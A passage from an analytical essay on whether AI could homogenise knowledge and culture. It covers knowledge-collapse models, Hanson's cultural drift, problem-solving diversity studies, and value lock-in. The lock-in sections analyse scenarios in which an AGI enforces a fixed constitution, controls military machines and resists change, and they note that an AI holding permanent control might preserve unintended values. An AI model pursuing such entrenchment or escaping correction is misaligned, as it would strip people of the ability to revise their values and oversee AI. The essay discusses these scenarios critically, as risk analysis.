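In an extension of the model, AI adds a constant supply of new general knowledge, so the stock no longer falls to zero. But more accurate personal advice still reduces human effort and lowers the stock. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to contribute most where a computer can check the results, as in games and formal proofs. Mathematics is one such field, but the model already suited it poorly, because the model assumes that knowledge decays and theorems do not go out of date. In medicine, an AI can propose a treatment in minutes, but testing it in a trial may take years and need many people.

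### Whether a collapse would last and how much harm it would do

In Peterson's model, a collapse can be easy to reverse. Public knowledge depends only on the 100 most recent contributions, so if all 25 people went back to the traditional way of learning and no new generation arrived, they would replace all 100 in four rounds. With generational turnover, recovery is harder because people no longer know of anything beyond the narrowed range. But Peterson also counts knowledge as lost if it survives in an archive and everyone thinks it is not worth looking up, so one curious historian could bring some of it back.

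The model of learning effort has a point of no return, but only when effort is highly elastic and knowledge has no other source. If a society still has enough general knowledge, regulators can suspend AI advice until people have rebuilt what was lost, then allow it again with limited accuracy. Below a certain level, knowledge keeps falling even without AI, because people know too little for further learning to seem worthwhile. Nobody in the model can pay researchers or fund schools, as a real government probably would well before that point.

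The distorted consensus in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* is also permanent, but only because the people in its model, unlike those in the trust-threshold model of false beliefs, receive no new evidence after the start.

Losing general knowledge of medicine, farming and engineering everywhere would be a global catastrophe. But fields differ in how strongly people respond to incentives and how fast knowledge goes out of date, so a collapse in one would not necessarily spread to the rest. Peterson's model offers even less support for a catastrophe, because its measure of distance from the truth does not translate into deaths or lost income. Peterson worries about slower innovation and a poorer culture, although losing rare ideas could also make groups worse at solving problems.

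*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims more broadly that AI could gradually destroy people's ability to form accurate shared beliefs, leading to disempowerment and "perhaps catastrophic risk". One mechanism it describes is personalised content that leaves people without a common picture of reality, which is nearly the opposite of homogenisation. Large losses of knowledge have happened before, and Peterson mentions the fall of the Western Roman Empire and the destruction of Baghdad's House of Wisdom. Those losses were regional and accompanied conquest or political breakdown, so they are poor evidence that a decline in learning alone can bring down a civilisation.

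A partial loss of knowledge could more plausibly make another disaster worse. If few doctors could still diagnose patients without AI, hospitals would be slower to notice a fault in their AI systems and would struggle to treat patients while engineers repaired it.

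## Whether a single world culture adapts less well

A society could keep all its knowledge and still decline if its customs no longer suited its circumstances. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this may have been happening to most of the world for more than a century. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that harmful customs used to disappear because the cultures that adopted them lost out to their neighbours, but that such customs can persist now that most cultures have merged. He calls this cultural drift, meaning change in norms and values that selection among competing cultures does not hold in check.

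### How competition between cultures removes harmful customs

People copy behaviour from parents, neighbours and anyone they admire. Customs that help a group survive, grow or attract imitators tend to spread, even if nobody understands why they work. Hanson sees this as natural selection acting on behaviour rather than on genes.

One person or company can easily change some kinds of behaviour, such as which software to use. Other customs change only when a whole society does, because law or social pressure makes everyone conform. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson gives the example of Iran's arrangement for organ donation. Other countries forbid it, so however well it works, it will spread only if whole countries change their laws. Customs of this kind improve mainly through competition between societies.

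In Hanson's account, that competition works only if there are many separate cultures, success or failure strongly affects them, and both the cultures and their circumstances change slowly.

Having a very large number of cultures matters most if each culture succeeds or fails as a whole. Suppose that every norm in every culture independently has an even chance of turning harmful over a century. With ten cultures, the chance that a given norm stays good in at least one of them is 99.9%. If societies can copy good norms from one another one at a time, ten cultures have a 99% chance of preserving ten such norms between them. But if a culture needs all ten norms at once and can't copy them, it has only one chance in 1,024 of keeping them all. The chance that at least one culture does so is about 9% among 100 cultures and close to 100% among 100,000.

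### From peasant villages to a world elite

Hanson believes that all four conditions have worsened since about 1700.

| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities | A few hundred national cultures at most, under one elite culture |
| Selection | War, famine and epidemics | Mainly differences in birth rates |
| Time for the world economy to double | About 1,000 years | Less than 20 years |
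| Attitude to cultural change | Communities tried to avoid it | Activists and youth movements seek it |

Most people in 1700 lived in largely self-sufficient communities of about a thousand people. Empires taxed them but mostly left their customs alone. In the late 19th century, governments began merging these communities into nations with a common language and market. Hanson argues that over the last century the elites of those nations have also merged, and that everyone else copies them.

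His evidence for this last step is mostly impressionistic. He says ambitious young people from every country now try to show they would fit into any international organisation. When Ivan asked for a numerical index of cultural variety, Hanson said the hard part was deciding how much weight to give each kind of difference. He allowed that as many as ten cultures might be left, still far fewer than hundreds of thousands. He does not count differences in food, clothing, festivals or favourite films, because they barely affect who survives or how many children people have.

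### The forecast of decline and replacement

Low fertility is Hanson's main example of a harmful result. He attributes it partly to shared norms about parenting, such as having children later in life and giving each child a lot of attention. He also suspects that cultural drift contributes to mental illness, drug addiction, excessive regulation and overspending on education and medicine.

If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to nearly stop. Societies would also become less liberal, because many adopted liberal values to keep up with successful rivals, and stagnation would remove that motive. Small, insular religious groups with many children would eventually take over. He compares them to the early Christians, who by his account came to dominate the Roman Empire by doubling in number every 20 years for three centuries.

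The Amish, one of Hanson's two main examples, number about 400,000 and have also been doubling every 20 years. At that rate they would reach 8 billion in about 286 years. If they grew by half every 20 years instead, it would take nearly 490. His other example is the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews. Hanson respects both groups but thinks that neither values open intellectual inquiry, which he most wants to preserve. He also expects the new dominant culture to grow rich, become uniform and decline in turn.

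Hanson places the loss of variety in the 19th and 20th centuries, before language models existed, so if he is right, the problem would exist without them.

### Whether variety helps groups solve problems

Hanson argues for many cultures by analogy. He says that fragmented habitats, such as coral reefs and rivers, produced more of today's life than large continuous ones, and that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones. When asked how large the biological effect was, he called it substantial but said he would have to go back to the papers. Other researchers have tested the benefits of variety directly, but in groups of problem solvers rather than whole cultures.

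The best-known result is from Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their simulation, 2,000 points on a circle each have a random value between 0 and 100, and simple programs search for a high one. Each program has three step sizes between 1 and 20, and moves whenever a step leads to a higher value. When one program gets stuck, the next continues from the same point, so a team stops only where none of its members can find a higher value. There are 6,840 possible programs. Teams of the ten best reached an average value of 93.5, while teams of ten chosen at random reached 96.1. The best programs used similar steps and tended to get stuck in the same places.

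The programs on random teams were individually almost as good as the best ones. In one run of a version with steps of up to 12, the best program scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3. The advantage of random teams in that version also fell from about two points to one when the teams grew from 10 members to 20.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which assumes that searching never makes a solution worse, that no program always finds the best solution, that some program can improve any solution that isn't the best, and that a single program performs best. Under these assumptions, for some team sizes, a team of programs drawn at random from a fixed set beats an equally large team of the best performers from a larger random draw from the same set.

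The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objects that this is almost true by definition. Suppose there are six kinds of program. A random team of 50 will almost certainly include all six, which together always find the best solution. The best 50 out of 10,000 draws will almost certainly be 50 copies of the single best program, which do no better than one copy. Employers do not face such a choice, because job applicants are not identical copies. Thompson also found that the theorem fails as stated unless every solution has a different value.

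She reproduced the simulation's result but disputed its explanation. She reasoned that if variety caused the random teams' success, teams with the greatest possible variety should do even better. But the most varied teams always did worse than the median of 200 random teams. This shows that Hong and Page's measure of variety does not reliably predict success, although some variety may still help. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends the mathematical criticism to the theorem's use in defence of democracy, but states that it does not aim to undermine the importance of diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the models and concludes that variety may sometimes beat ability, but that these models cannot reliably show when.

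Other work suggests that the answer depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier research found variety more important for estimating quantities and ability more important for difficult technical problems. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random groups tend to be more varied than groups of experts when a problem has many possible ways to search and many solutions that look good until one tries something very different. Choosing cultural norms may well be such a problem, since changing one custom can do harm unless others change with it.

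### How much contact is best

For cultures, the amount of contact between groups may matter more than the mix of people within one group. Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) simulates scientists choosing between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist uses the method that looks better to them, then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of some colleagues. If everyone sees everyone's results, the whole community can abandon the better method after a run of bad luck, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections took longer to agree on a method but more often agreed on the better one.

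Zollman's real-world example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which most researchers dropped after a large 1954 study but which later proved correct. Disagreement can also last too long. In the simulation, scientists with both few connections and stubborn initial opinions often failed to agree. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) later showed that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, for instance when the two methods are nearly equal and each scientist has little data.

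Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd found a similar benefit in an experiment with people, reported in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016). Participants played a computer game in which the best solutions required combining discoveries from different lines of development. In fully connected groups, people copied the most successful member and soon pursued the same line. Partly connected groups of the same size continued to pursue more lines and produced complex solutions that no fully connected group reached.

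*Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) reports a simulation in which mixing people of different abilities worked best. But in the long run it also worked best for neighbours to have similar knowledge, because this kept the population as a whole more varied. Hanson's theory similarly requires differences between societies, even if each society is uniform internally.

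These results favour groups that keep some distance but still exchange ideas. They do not show that humanity needs hundreds of thousands of cultures. The tasks also had a fixed score, whereas people disagree about what counts as success for a norm about marriage or religion.

Joseph Henrich's 2004 study of Tasmania, *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, suggests that too little contact with other groups can be dangerous. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants had very simple tools. Archaeologists have found that their ancestors made bone tools and ate fish but later gave up both. Henrich proposed that the population was too small to keep up difficult skills.

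In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. A typical copy falls short by α, but luck and experiment spread the results by β, so a few learners surpass their teacher. With N learners, average skill changes by β(ln N + 0.577) − α each generation. A larger population is more likely to include someone exceptionally lucky, whom the next generation can copy. If α is nine times β, the break-even population is about 4,550, so a population of 4,000 gradually loses the skill and one of 5,000 improves it.

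Critics dispute both the Tasmanian case and the general link between population size and complex technology. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for their environment, so giving some up need not have been a loss. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argued that the archaeological evidence does not support the general link. Boyd, in an interview quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay Ivan wrote after talking to Hanson, calls Henrich's model very stylised. In that model, skill grows without limit above a threshold population and falls to nothing below it. A revised version in which complicated skills take longer to learn gives diminishing returns to population instead. Whichever version is right, the argument supports pooling ideas across a large population, which a single world culture does very well. Hanson accepts that breaking the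 world into many insular groups would greatly reduce innovation.

### Whether a shared culture causes low fertility

The history of birth rates only partly fits Hanson's theory. France's birth rate began to fall in the 18th century, about a hundred years before the nation-building he describes there. Birth rates later fell in countries with very different religions and governments as people moved to cities, stayed longer in school and gained access to contraception. Separate cultures can reach the same norm because their circumstances become similar, so low fertility in many countries does not prove that they share a culture.

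Imitation probably contributed too. In parts of Europe, the fall in fertility followed language boundaries more closely than economic ones, which suggests that cultural separation delayed it. The Amish and Haredim show that people can live in a rich country and still have large families if their community keeps its own norms. But these groups, and the higher fertility of religious people generally, show that some important variety has survived.

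Whether low fertility is a failure depends on what "adaptive" means. A commenter on Hanson's post *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* objected that he confuses a culture's ability to spread with its members' tendency to have children. A culture whose members have few children can still grow by attracting other people's children. Ivan pointed out that European cities lasted for centuries even though deaths outnumbered births, because people kept arriving from the countryside. Hanson answered that a declining civilisation attracts converts only while it remains large and appealing. That may be true, but such converts could delay the takeover he predicts for a long time, and the groups they left would grow more slowly.

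### Whether innovation makes up for worse norms

Hanson accepts that technology and business practices still vary and improve at record rates. He expects this to stop because, in the growth models he relies on, progress depends on how much economic activity there is compared with all earlier activity. Suppose technology improves by the same proportion each time humanity's total past output doubles. While the economy doubles every 20 years, that total also doubles every 20 years and stays at about 29 times the current year's output. If output then shrank by 1% a year forever, all future output would add up to about 100 times the output of the year the decline began. The total could double only about twice more, which would bring as much progress as 43 years at the old rate. Hanson's own estimate, in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, is a bit over half a century.

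*Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out that Charles Jones, whose work on population decline Hanson cites, writes that his results "are not a forecast". Boyd doubts that innovation now depends so heavily on population, because universities and other specialised institutions have made it more efficient. He would worry about a population of 100,000 but considers 10 billion plenty. Hanson thinks Boyd has overlooked the relevant economics.

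AI is a stronger reason to doubt the forecast. Hanson agrees that the economy could keep growing and innovating if machines replaced the missing workers cheaply enough. AI systems already contribute to mathematics and science, so research need not decline with the population. Ivan thinks Hanson is too pessimistic about how soon such machines will arrive, and recent progress supports Ivan.

Better technology would not necessarily repair harmful norms, but governments can try to change norms without waiting for a culture to die out. Hanson replies that China's leaders know about their country's low fertility and have unusual power over society, yet still have not done enough to fix the problem. This is good evidence that recognising a problem is not enough, but weaker evidence that deliberate correction must fail, since governments have had only a few decades to try and could learn from one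 another's attempts.

### What AI would change

Hanson's writing about AI mostly concerns machines that live and work as members of society, not chatbots that make their users more alike. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* applies his four conditions to these machines. Selection would become much stronger, because companies could copy digital workers until wages fell to subsistence level. Circumstances would also change faster, and the economy might double every few months. He sees no reason for the machines' norms to drift at a very different rate from ours. The effect on variety is unclear, because cheaper communication would make cultures more alike, while different groups might handle the arrival of AI in different ways.

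Hanson therefore thinks that AI could solve the population problem without ending cultural drift. If people forced AI systems to share human values, human culture's drift would carry over to them. He considers this a neglected drawback of AI safety work. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he is a little more hopeful, because people seem willing to give markets more freedom to shape AI than to shape family life or government. Competition might then produce better-adapted AI cultures.

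The reader who questioned Hanson's use of "adaptive" asks why anyone would want this, since an obvious adaptation for an AI culture would be to leave humans out. Competition for profit and copies would not by itself preserve anything people value. Hanson's remedy could therefore cause a worse catastrophe than the one he hopes to prevent.

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues argue in *Machine Culture* that AI, including language models, affects how new ideas arise, how people pass them on and which ones survive. AI can add variety, as it did in the board game Go. The quality of professional players' decisions barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Some of the improvement came from moves that differed both from earlier human play and from AlphaGo's. But a new norm about marriage is harder to test than a new move in Go,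 because it needs other people's cooperation and its effects may take generations to appear.

Brinkmann and colleagues describe two opposite possibilities for culture as a whole. A few dominant models could make the world more uniform, especially if they learn from their own output. Or personalised models could reinforce each user's existing outlook until people no longer share a picture of the world, which the researchers compare to the Tower of Babel. They present their predictions as tentative and call for research on how much diversity is healthy.

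The experiment with Indian and American writers suggests that models can reduce differences between cultures as well as within them. But Hanson would call a blander description of biryani a shallow change, because his theory concerns norms such as when to marry, how many children to have and which behaviour to forbid. To learn whether models are making those norms more alike, researchers would have to follow people in several countries who ask models for advice on such matters, and see what they do.

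If Hanson is right that most variety disappeared long ago, language models can remove only what is left. That could still matter, because the last few independent cultures are the most valuable. In the earlier calculation for a single norm, going from 100,000 cultures to ten lowers the chance of keeping the norm in good order by only a tenth of a percentage point, to 99.9%, while going from ten to one lowers it to 50%.

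### Whether civilisation would recover

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks why Hanson's forecast is a problem for humanity and not just for today's dominant culture. If the Amish replace a culture that cannot sustain itself, selection among cultures is working again. Hanson replied that people who value their culture have reason to prevent its replacement, as Romans who liked theirs had reason to resist the Christians. This gives people who value free inquiry or gender equality good reason to worry, but it does not show that humanity would lose its future.

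In a talk quoted in the same post, Hanson said of the takeover that "it's not existential", though he called several centuries of decline pretty bad. A worldwide fall in population, wealth and freedom would be a global catastrophe by the broader definitions, but not a permanent one, because in his account another civilisation then rises.

Recovery might be slow. Ivan suggested that small communities could preserve knowledge through the decline, as monasteries did after Rome fell. Hanson answered that the new rulers might destroy whatever offended them, and that much industrial skill survives only while people practise it. He still expects people to rediscover most of the technology eventually, but is less sure that open inquiry would return.

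The cycle itself could also become permanent. In his later work, Bostrom counts repeated collapse as an existential catastrophe if civilisation never reaches technological maturity. Hanson does expect civilisations to rise and fall until people learn to prevent cultural drift, but each new civilisation would have another chance to learn this. The loss would be permanent only if every successor failed, or if one of them stopped its values from changing at all, which is the opposite of drift.

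## Whether moral values could be fixed too early

If a civilisation's values could never change, it could not correct its moral mistakes. This is the most direct way that lost diversity could lead to an existential catastrophe. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this setting of moral views "value lock-in" and made it a main theme of his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may cool and set into a beautiful or deformed shape.

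The argument is that past majorities accepted practices that now seem monstrous, so today's majority is probably making similar moral errors. People recognised the past errors partly because some disagreed with the majority. If the whole world came to share one set of values, and somebody then gained the means to preserve it, its errors could last as long as civilisation does. Language models could contribute to the first step by making people's values more alike, but preserving those values would take much more than models giving similar answers.

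### Moral error and dissent

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that an unpopular opinion may be true, and that anyone who silences it assumes they cannot be wrong. Even a false opinion is useful, because people who never have to defend a true belief forget the reasons for it. Mill extended the argument from opinions to ways of life and wanted society to permit different "experiments of living". He thought persecution could suppress a truth, but that truth's real advantage is that people can rediscover it after each suppression, until it reappears at a time when it can survive. A society that could permanently prevent rediscovery would remove that advantage.

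MacAskill's main historical example is slavery. Wyman-McCarthy writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all believed it could not be changed. In 1738 Benjamin Lay, a Pennsylvania Quaker and early opponent of slavery, drove a sword into a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice at a Quaker meeting where some of those present owned slaves. The Quakers disowned him, but 20 years later they began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves. MacAskill concludes that moral progress needs "morally motivated heretics".

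Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that this account leaves out revolution, war and the buying off of slave owners. MacAskill discusses Lay but not Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, or Abraham Lincoln. The objection weakens the case that dissent is a sufficient remedy, since enslaved people already knew slavery was wrong and lacked only the power to end it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that many countries abolished the slave trade and slavery under British pressure. Dissenters helped to change Britain, which then made other countries' laws more like its own, so in this case greater similarity between countries spread the correction.

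Dissenters may matter more when the victims of a moral error cannot resist. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot organise against it. Developers might also create digital minds that never complain about their servitude. If either practice is a grave wrong, someone other than the victims will have to point it out.

### How sameness differs from permanence

Suppose a varied world has a 10% chance per century of correcting a particular moral error, and a uniform world has a 1% chance. The error would last about 1,000 years on average in the varied world and 10,000 in the uniform one. The additional 9,000 years would be dreadful for the people living through them, but would be less than a thousandth of the history of a civilisation that lasted ten million years. The error would be permanent only if the chance of correcting it fell almost to zero and stayed there.

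Uniformity imposed by law has often been short-lived. In the 1550s, Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Soon after Mary died, her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass and punished people for missing Anglican services.

Diversity alone does not protect dissent. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, began in 1209 and killed about 200,000 people. By 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. A dictator with better technology could eliminate every rival view, even in a world that had been highly diverse.

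Values could become permanent even if humanity stayed diverse. MacAskill thinks a group holding a star system could plausibly defend it against a much stronger attacker because of the distances involved. If so, the groups that first settled space could each keep their own values indefinitely. No group could then correct another's mistakes by force, and persuasion would work only on those willing to listen.

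### Whether models share moral positions

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two moral surveys to ten American and ten Chinese models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. One survey has 36 statements about matters such as care, loyalty and purity. They took 19 questions from the other, which ask whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. All 20 models answered both surveys more like Americans than Chinese people, even though the Chinese government requires models to embody socialist values. On the 19 questions, this tendency was only about a tenth weaker in the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made little difference.

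Haslett and colleagues suspect the causes include English-heavy training data, the use of American models' output to train Chinese ones, and post-training that stresses harmlessness. The Americans and the models rated care highly, while the Chinese participants gave it only average ratings. However, the 36-statement survey doesn't distinguish the two populations well. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese participants' answers, although the models' answers leaned towards the Americans' much more strongly.

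The shared outlook is not simply American individualism. In a test of moral dilemmas, *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025) found that both Chinese and Western models favoured the community over the individual and truth over loyalty. Those models are now old, but newer ones also resemble each other when they act for users rather than answer surveys. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models from ten families tasks in which two values conflicted, then scored what the models did. On a list of five moral values, care or loyalty came first for 11 of the models. All five values came out in the same order for four models from three families, two of them Chinese. On a separate list of everyday values, privacy came last or second to last for every model.

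Models disagree much more about difficult cases. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from four American companies on more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 cases, and most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while Gemini models leaned towards emotional depth, and Grok and OpenAI's models towards efficiency. The researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so everyday requests would show less of it. Many of the disagreements are also about how best to help someone, and models can differ on that while ranking broad values the same way.

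People may welcome a narrower range of moral views. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that people and models drew from stories in several languages. The models' morals varied less across languages than people's did. They appealed more often to security and benevolence, and less often to power and pleasure. Readers preferred human-written morals from their own culture to those from other cultures, but they liked the models' morals even more. Competition for users may therefore do little to restore variety.

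These shared positions are easy to change, though. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the language of a request alters models' moral judgements, and that an assigned persona alters them further. Dong and colleagues changed the models' priorities by running the models in different software, and changed those priorities more by giving the models written instructions for particular skills. Anyone who wanted to make the present consensus permanent would have to stop developers and users from altering it.

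### What could make values last

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any intellectual work people can, would make this technically possible. They define global value lock-in as an event after which powerful actors hold a much smaller range of values than once seemed possible and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

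In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how moral values might become fixed. In his scenario, a dominant government writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand and enforce it. The government then makes all military and police machines obey the AGI, and stores copies of it in many places. As the AI systems in use learn and change, officials or other AIs reload the original to check that those systems still follow the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

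Copying can make digital information extremely durable. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted each year, and a majority vote restores the damaged copies annually. With five copies, a majority would be corrupted in the same year about once in 100,000 years. With 15, this would happen about once in 1.7 trillion years. But voting corrects only independent faults. If every copy made the same mistake in a new situation, the vote would not correct it.

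To last, a constitution would also have to survive rivals. A single world authority would have none, but MacAskill thinks that two countries could also bind themselves by treaty if each could verify that the other's military AIs were built to obey the treaty. Long-lasting control might begin with leaders who were secure for only ten years and used that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Their control would become permanent only if each period made the next one safer. If they had a 10% chance of losing power at each stage, they would have only a 4% chance of surviving 30 stages. If the risk instead halved at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they would have an 81% chance of never losing power.

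A society could fix its moral values without a dictator if it controlled the values of the next generation. Human values change partly because children do not fully inherit their parents' views. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs whose preferences people can choose, so a society might design its successors to share its current morals and never rebel. Developers already try to shape each new model's values, and a company that trains a new model on an older one's answers may pass on some values by accident. At present, a rival or a later team can still train the next model differently.

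Homogenisation could make all of this easier, because fewer people would object to a permanent constitution if they already agreed with it. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias review of the book, quotes MacAskill's point that values would face much less pressure to change if the whole world shared them.

### Whether permanent stability is possible

Hanson doubts that AGI would bring stable values merely because it could live forever. Firms, cities and nations can outlast their members, yet their values change. Software can last indefinitely, but it decays as the systems around it change. He also sees no reason why immortal beings would stop competing. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely.

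MacAskill's mechanisms partly address this. Nations change partly because new citizens replace old ones, whereas a government could replace a faulty AI with an exact copy of the original. Software decay is harder to dismiss, because even a perfectly preserved constitution has to apply to inventions and conflicts its writers never imagined. MacAskill expects such surprises to become rarer as civilisation approaches the limits of technology. Until then, an enforcing AI would have to interpret old goals in new circumstances without gradually changing them, and nobody has shown that a system can do this for centuries. Current methods of giving AI systems goals are also unreliable, which makes a chosen set of values harder to preserve and means that a system that gained permanent control might preserve unintended ones.

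Hanson's other main doubt is about the takeover itself. He thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios could plausibly lead to permanent rule, the one in which a single AI rapidly surpasses everyone else, and he considers that unlikely. MacAskill replies in the later essay that if AI speeds up its own improvement, even a small lead could soon become decisive. So far, several leading AI companies have stayed close to one another, which fits Hanson's view better, but that could change once AI does most of the research.

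Hanson thinks even a worldwide regime would not last forever, because it would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That would be too late to help most people living under the regime, and the aliens might not bring better values.

### Whether agreement is a sign of moral progress

If people are converging on better values, preserving those values might do little harm. Over the last few centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery and towards democracy and women's rights. In the World Values Survey, societies tend to move from traditional towards secular values as they industrialise, and from concern with survival towards self-expression as they then grow richer. Mill himself expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved.

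*Convergence and Compromise* gives several reasons for caution. Modern people judge progress by modern values, so history will seem to lead towards their views whatever those are. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill said that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people today would regard their victory as moral progress. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, and that advantage could disappear once human labour is no longer needed. Pressure to conform also explains some agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after a long conflict with the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

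Current agreement may also be shallow. People with very different ideals all value health and wealth, because these help with almost any goal. The essay compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would be drawn towards the best possible path over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against expecting this of every society that survives. An immortal dictator might learn what is morally right and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Even without a dictator, people might act on self-interest or a mistaken ideology, or earlier decisions might prevent them from doing what they now think best.

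Great wealth may not be enough to motivate people to do good. The hopeful view is that people's selfish wants usually weaken as they get richer, while their wish to do good may not, so a rich enough society might spend nearly everything on doing good even if its members cared about it only slightly. But some selfish wants, such as living longer or being richer than everyone else, have no obvious limit, and idealists can spend without limit on the wrong things, such as temples to their favoured god. Today's billionaires are weak evidence against the hopeful view. They give away around $50 billion a year, about 6% of the $800 billion their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return.

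People may not automatically converge on the same values, whether or not moral truths exist. They may find moral truths alien and refuse to act on them. If there are no such truths, the right values might be those a person would hold after ideal reflection, and people who start with different ideals have little reason to end up with the same ones. On this view, a society's values can still be mistaken, in the sense that its own members would reject them if they thought harder.

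### Whether diversity would protect bad values

Diversity preserves cruel values along with good ones. If Britain had respected every country's view of slavery, the slave trade would have lasted longer. Permanently separate societies could be worse, because no outsider could stop one from torturing its members.

People must be free to criticise and change the rules in order to correct errors, but the same law can still apply to everyone on some matters. For example, slavery can be banned everywhere while people remain free to argue about the ban. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* credits recent moral progress to institutions such as free speech and religious tolerance, which protect debate without requiring anyone to tolerate slavery.

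Dividing power among groups with different values could also help. Suppose only one in ten value systems leads to a good future and the rest produce nothing of value. If one randomly chosen system controls everything, the chance of total failure is 90%. If ten independently chosen systems each control a tenth, that chance falls to 35%, though the average result is the same. Groups might improve on this by trading. *Convergence and Compromise* imagines one group that wants an ordinary utopia in the Milky Way and another that wants to fill all the other reachable galaxies with happy beings. Both could get nearly everything they want. However, the calculation assumes that bad systems produce nothing worse than zero value. If some produced great suffering, dividing power would make it more likely that at least one of them held power somewhere.

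MacAskill's preferred safeguard is a "long reflection", a period of perhaps centuries in which humanity is safe from disaster and debates what to value before making irreversible choices. He also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law limits companies. If some lock-in is unavoidable, he would rather lock in open-minded, exploratory values than narrow ones, according to Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023). He acknowledges the paradox that preventing bad lock-in may require locking in some institutions now.

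Hanson objects that an authority strong enough to enforce the reflection could itself fix values permanently. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on a world government, but less so for safeguards that make decisions expire. *Beyond Existential Risk*, for example, suggests that major treaties should lapse unless countries renew them, and that governments should temporarily ban claims to resources in space.

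### How much depends on permanence

The argument depends most on the premise that somebody will gain the power to stop values from changing and will use it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this is 10%, and that the preserved values would be disastrous 50% of the time in a varied world and 60% of the time in a uniform one. Homogenisation would then raise the risk of disastrous values being fixed from 5% to 6%. If the chance of anyone fixing values were only 0.1%, the same loss of variety would raise the risk from 0.05% to 0.06%.

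Homogenisation might also change the chance that somebody tries to entrench their values. Shared values could make a world government easier to form. But people often entrench their values because they fear a hostile ideology will replace those values, and they would have less to fear in a more uniform world. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

*Beyond Existential Risk* considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. It bases this judgement on how AGI might develop, because history has no example of values that could not change.

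Whether lock-in would be an existential catastrophe also depends on how good the preserved values are. If a peaceful, prosperous world with many cultures is close to the best humanity could achieve, making today's better liberal values permanent might lose little of the future's potential value and count only as a trajectory change. MacAskill thinks that far fewer possible futures come close to the best. In *Convergence and Compromise*, he estimates that a surviving civilisation can expect to achieve only 5–10% of the value it could have. If he is right, people could lose most of what the future might have held by preserving values that seem decent to them.

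## When many systems make the same mistake at once

Institutions that rely on the same AI system, or on systems that reason alike, could do widespread harm in a day by all making the same mistake. Researchers call this dependence algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single variety, where one disease can destroy the whole crop. Such harm wouldn't require anyone's values to change, whereas locking in a civilisation's values would take years of deliberate effort.

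### How a shared cause changes the odds

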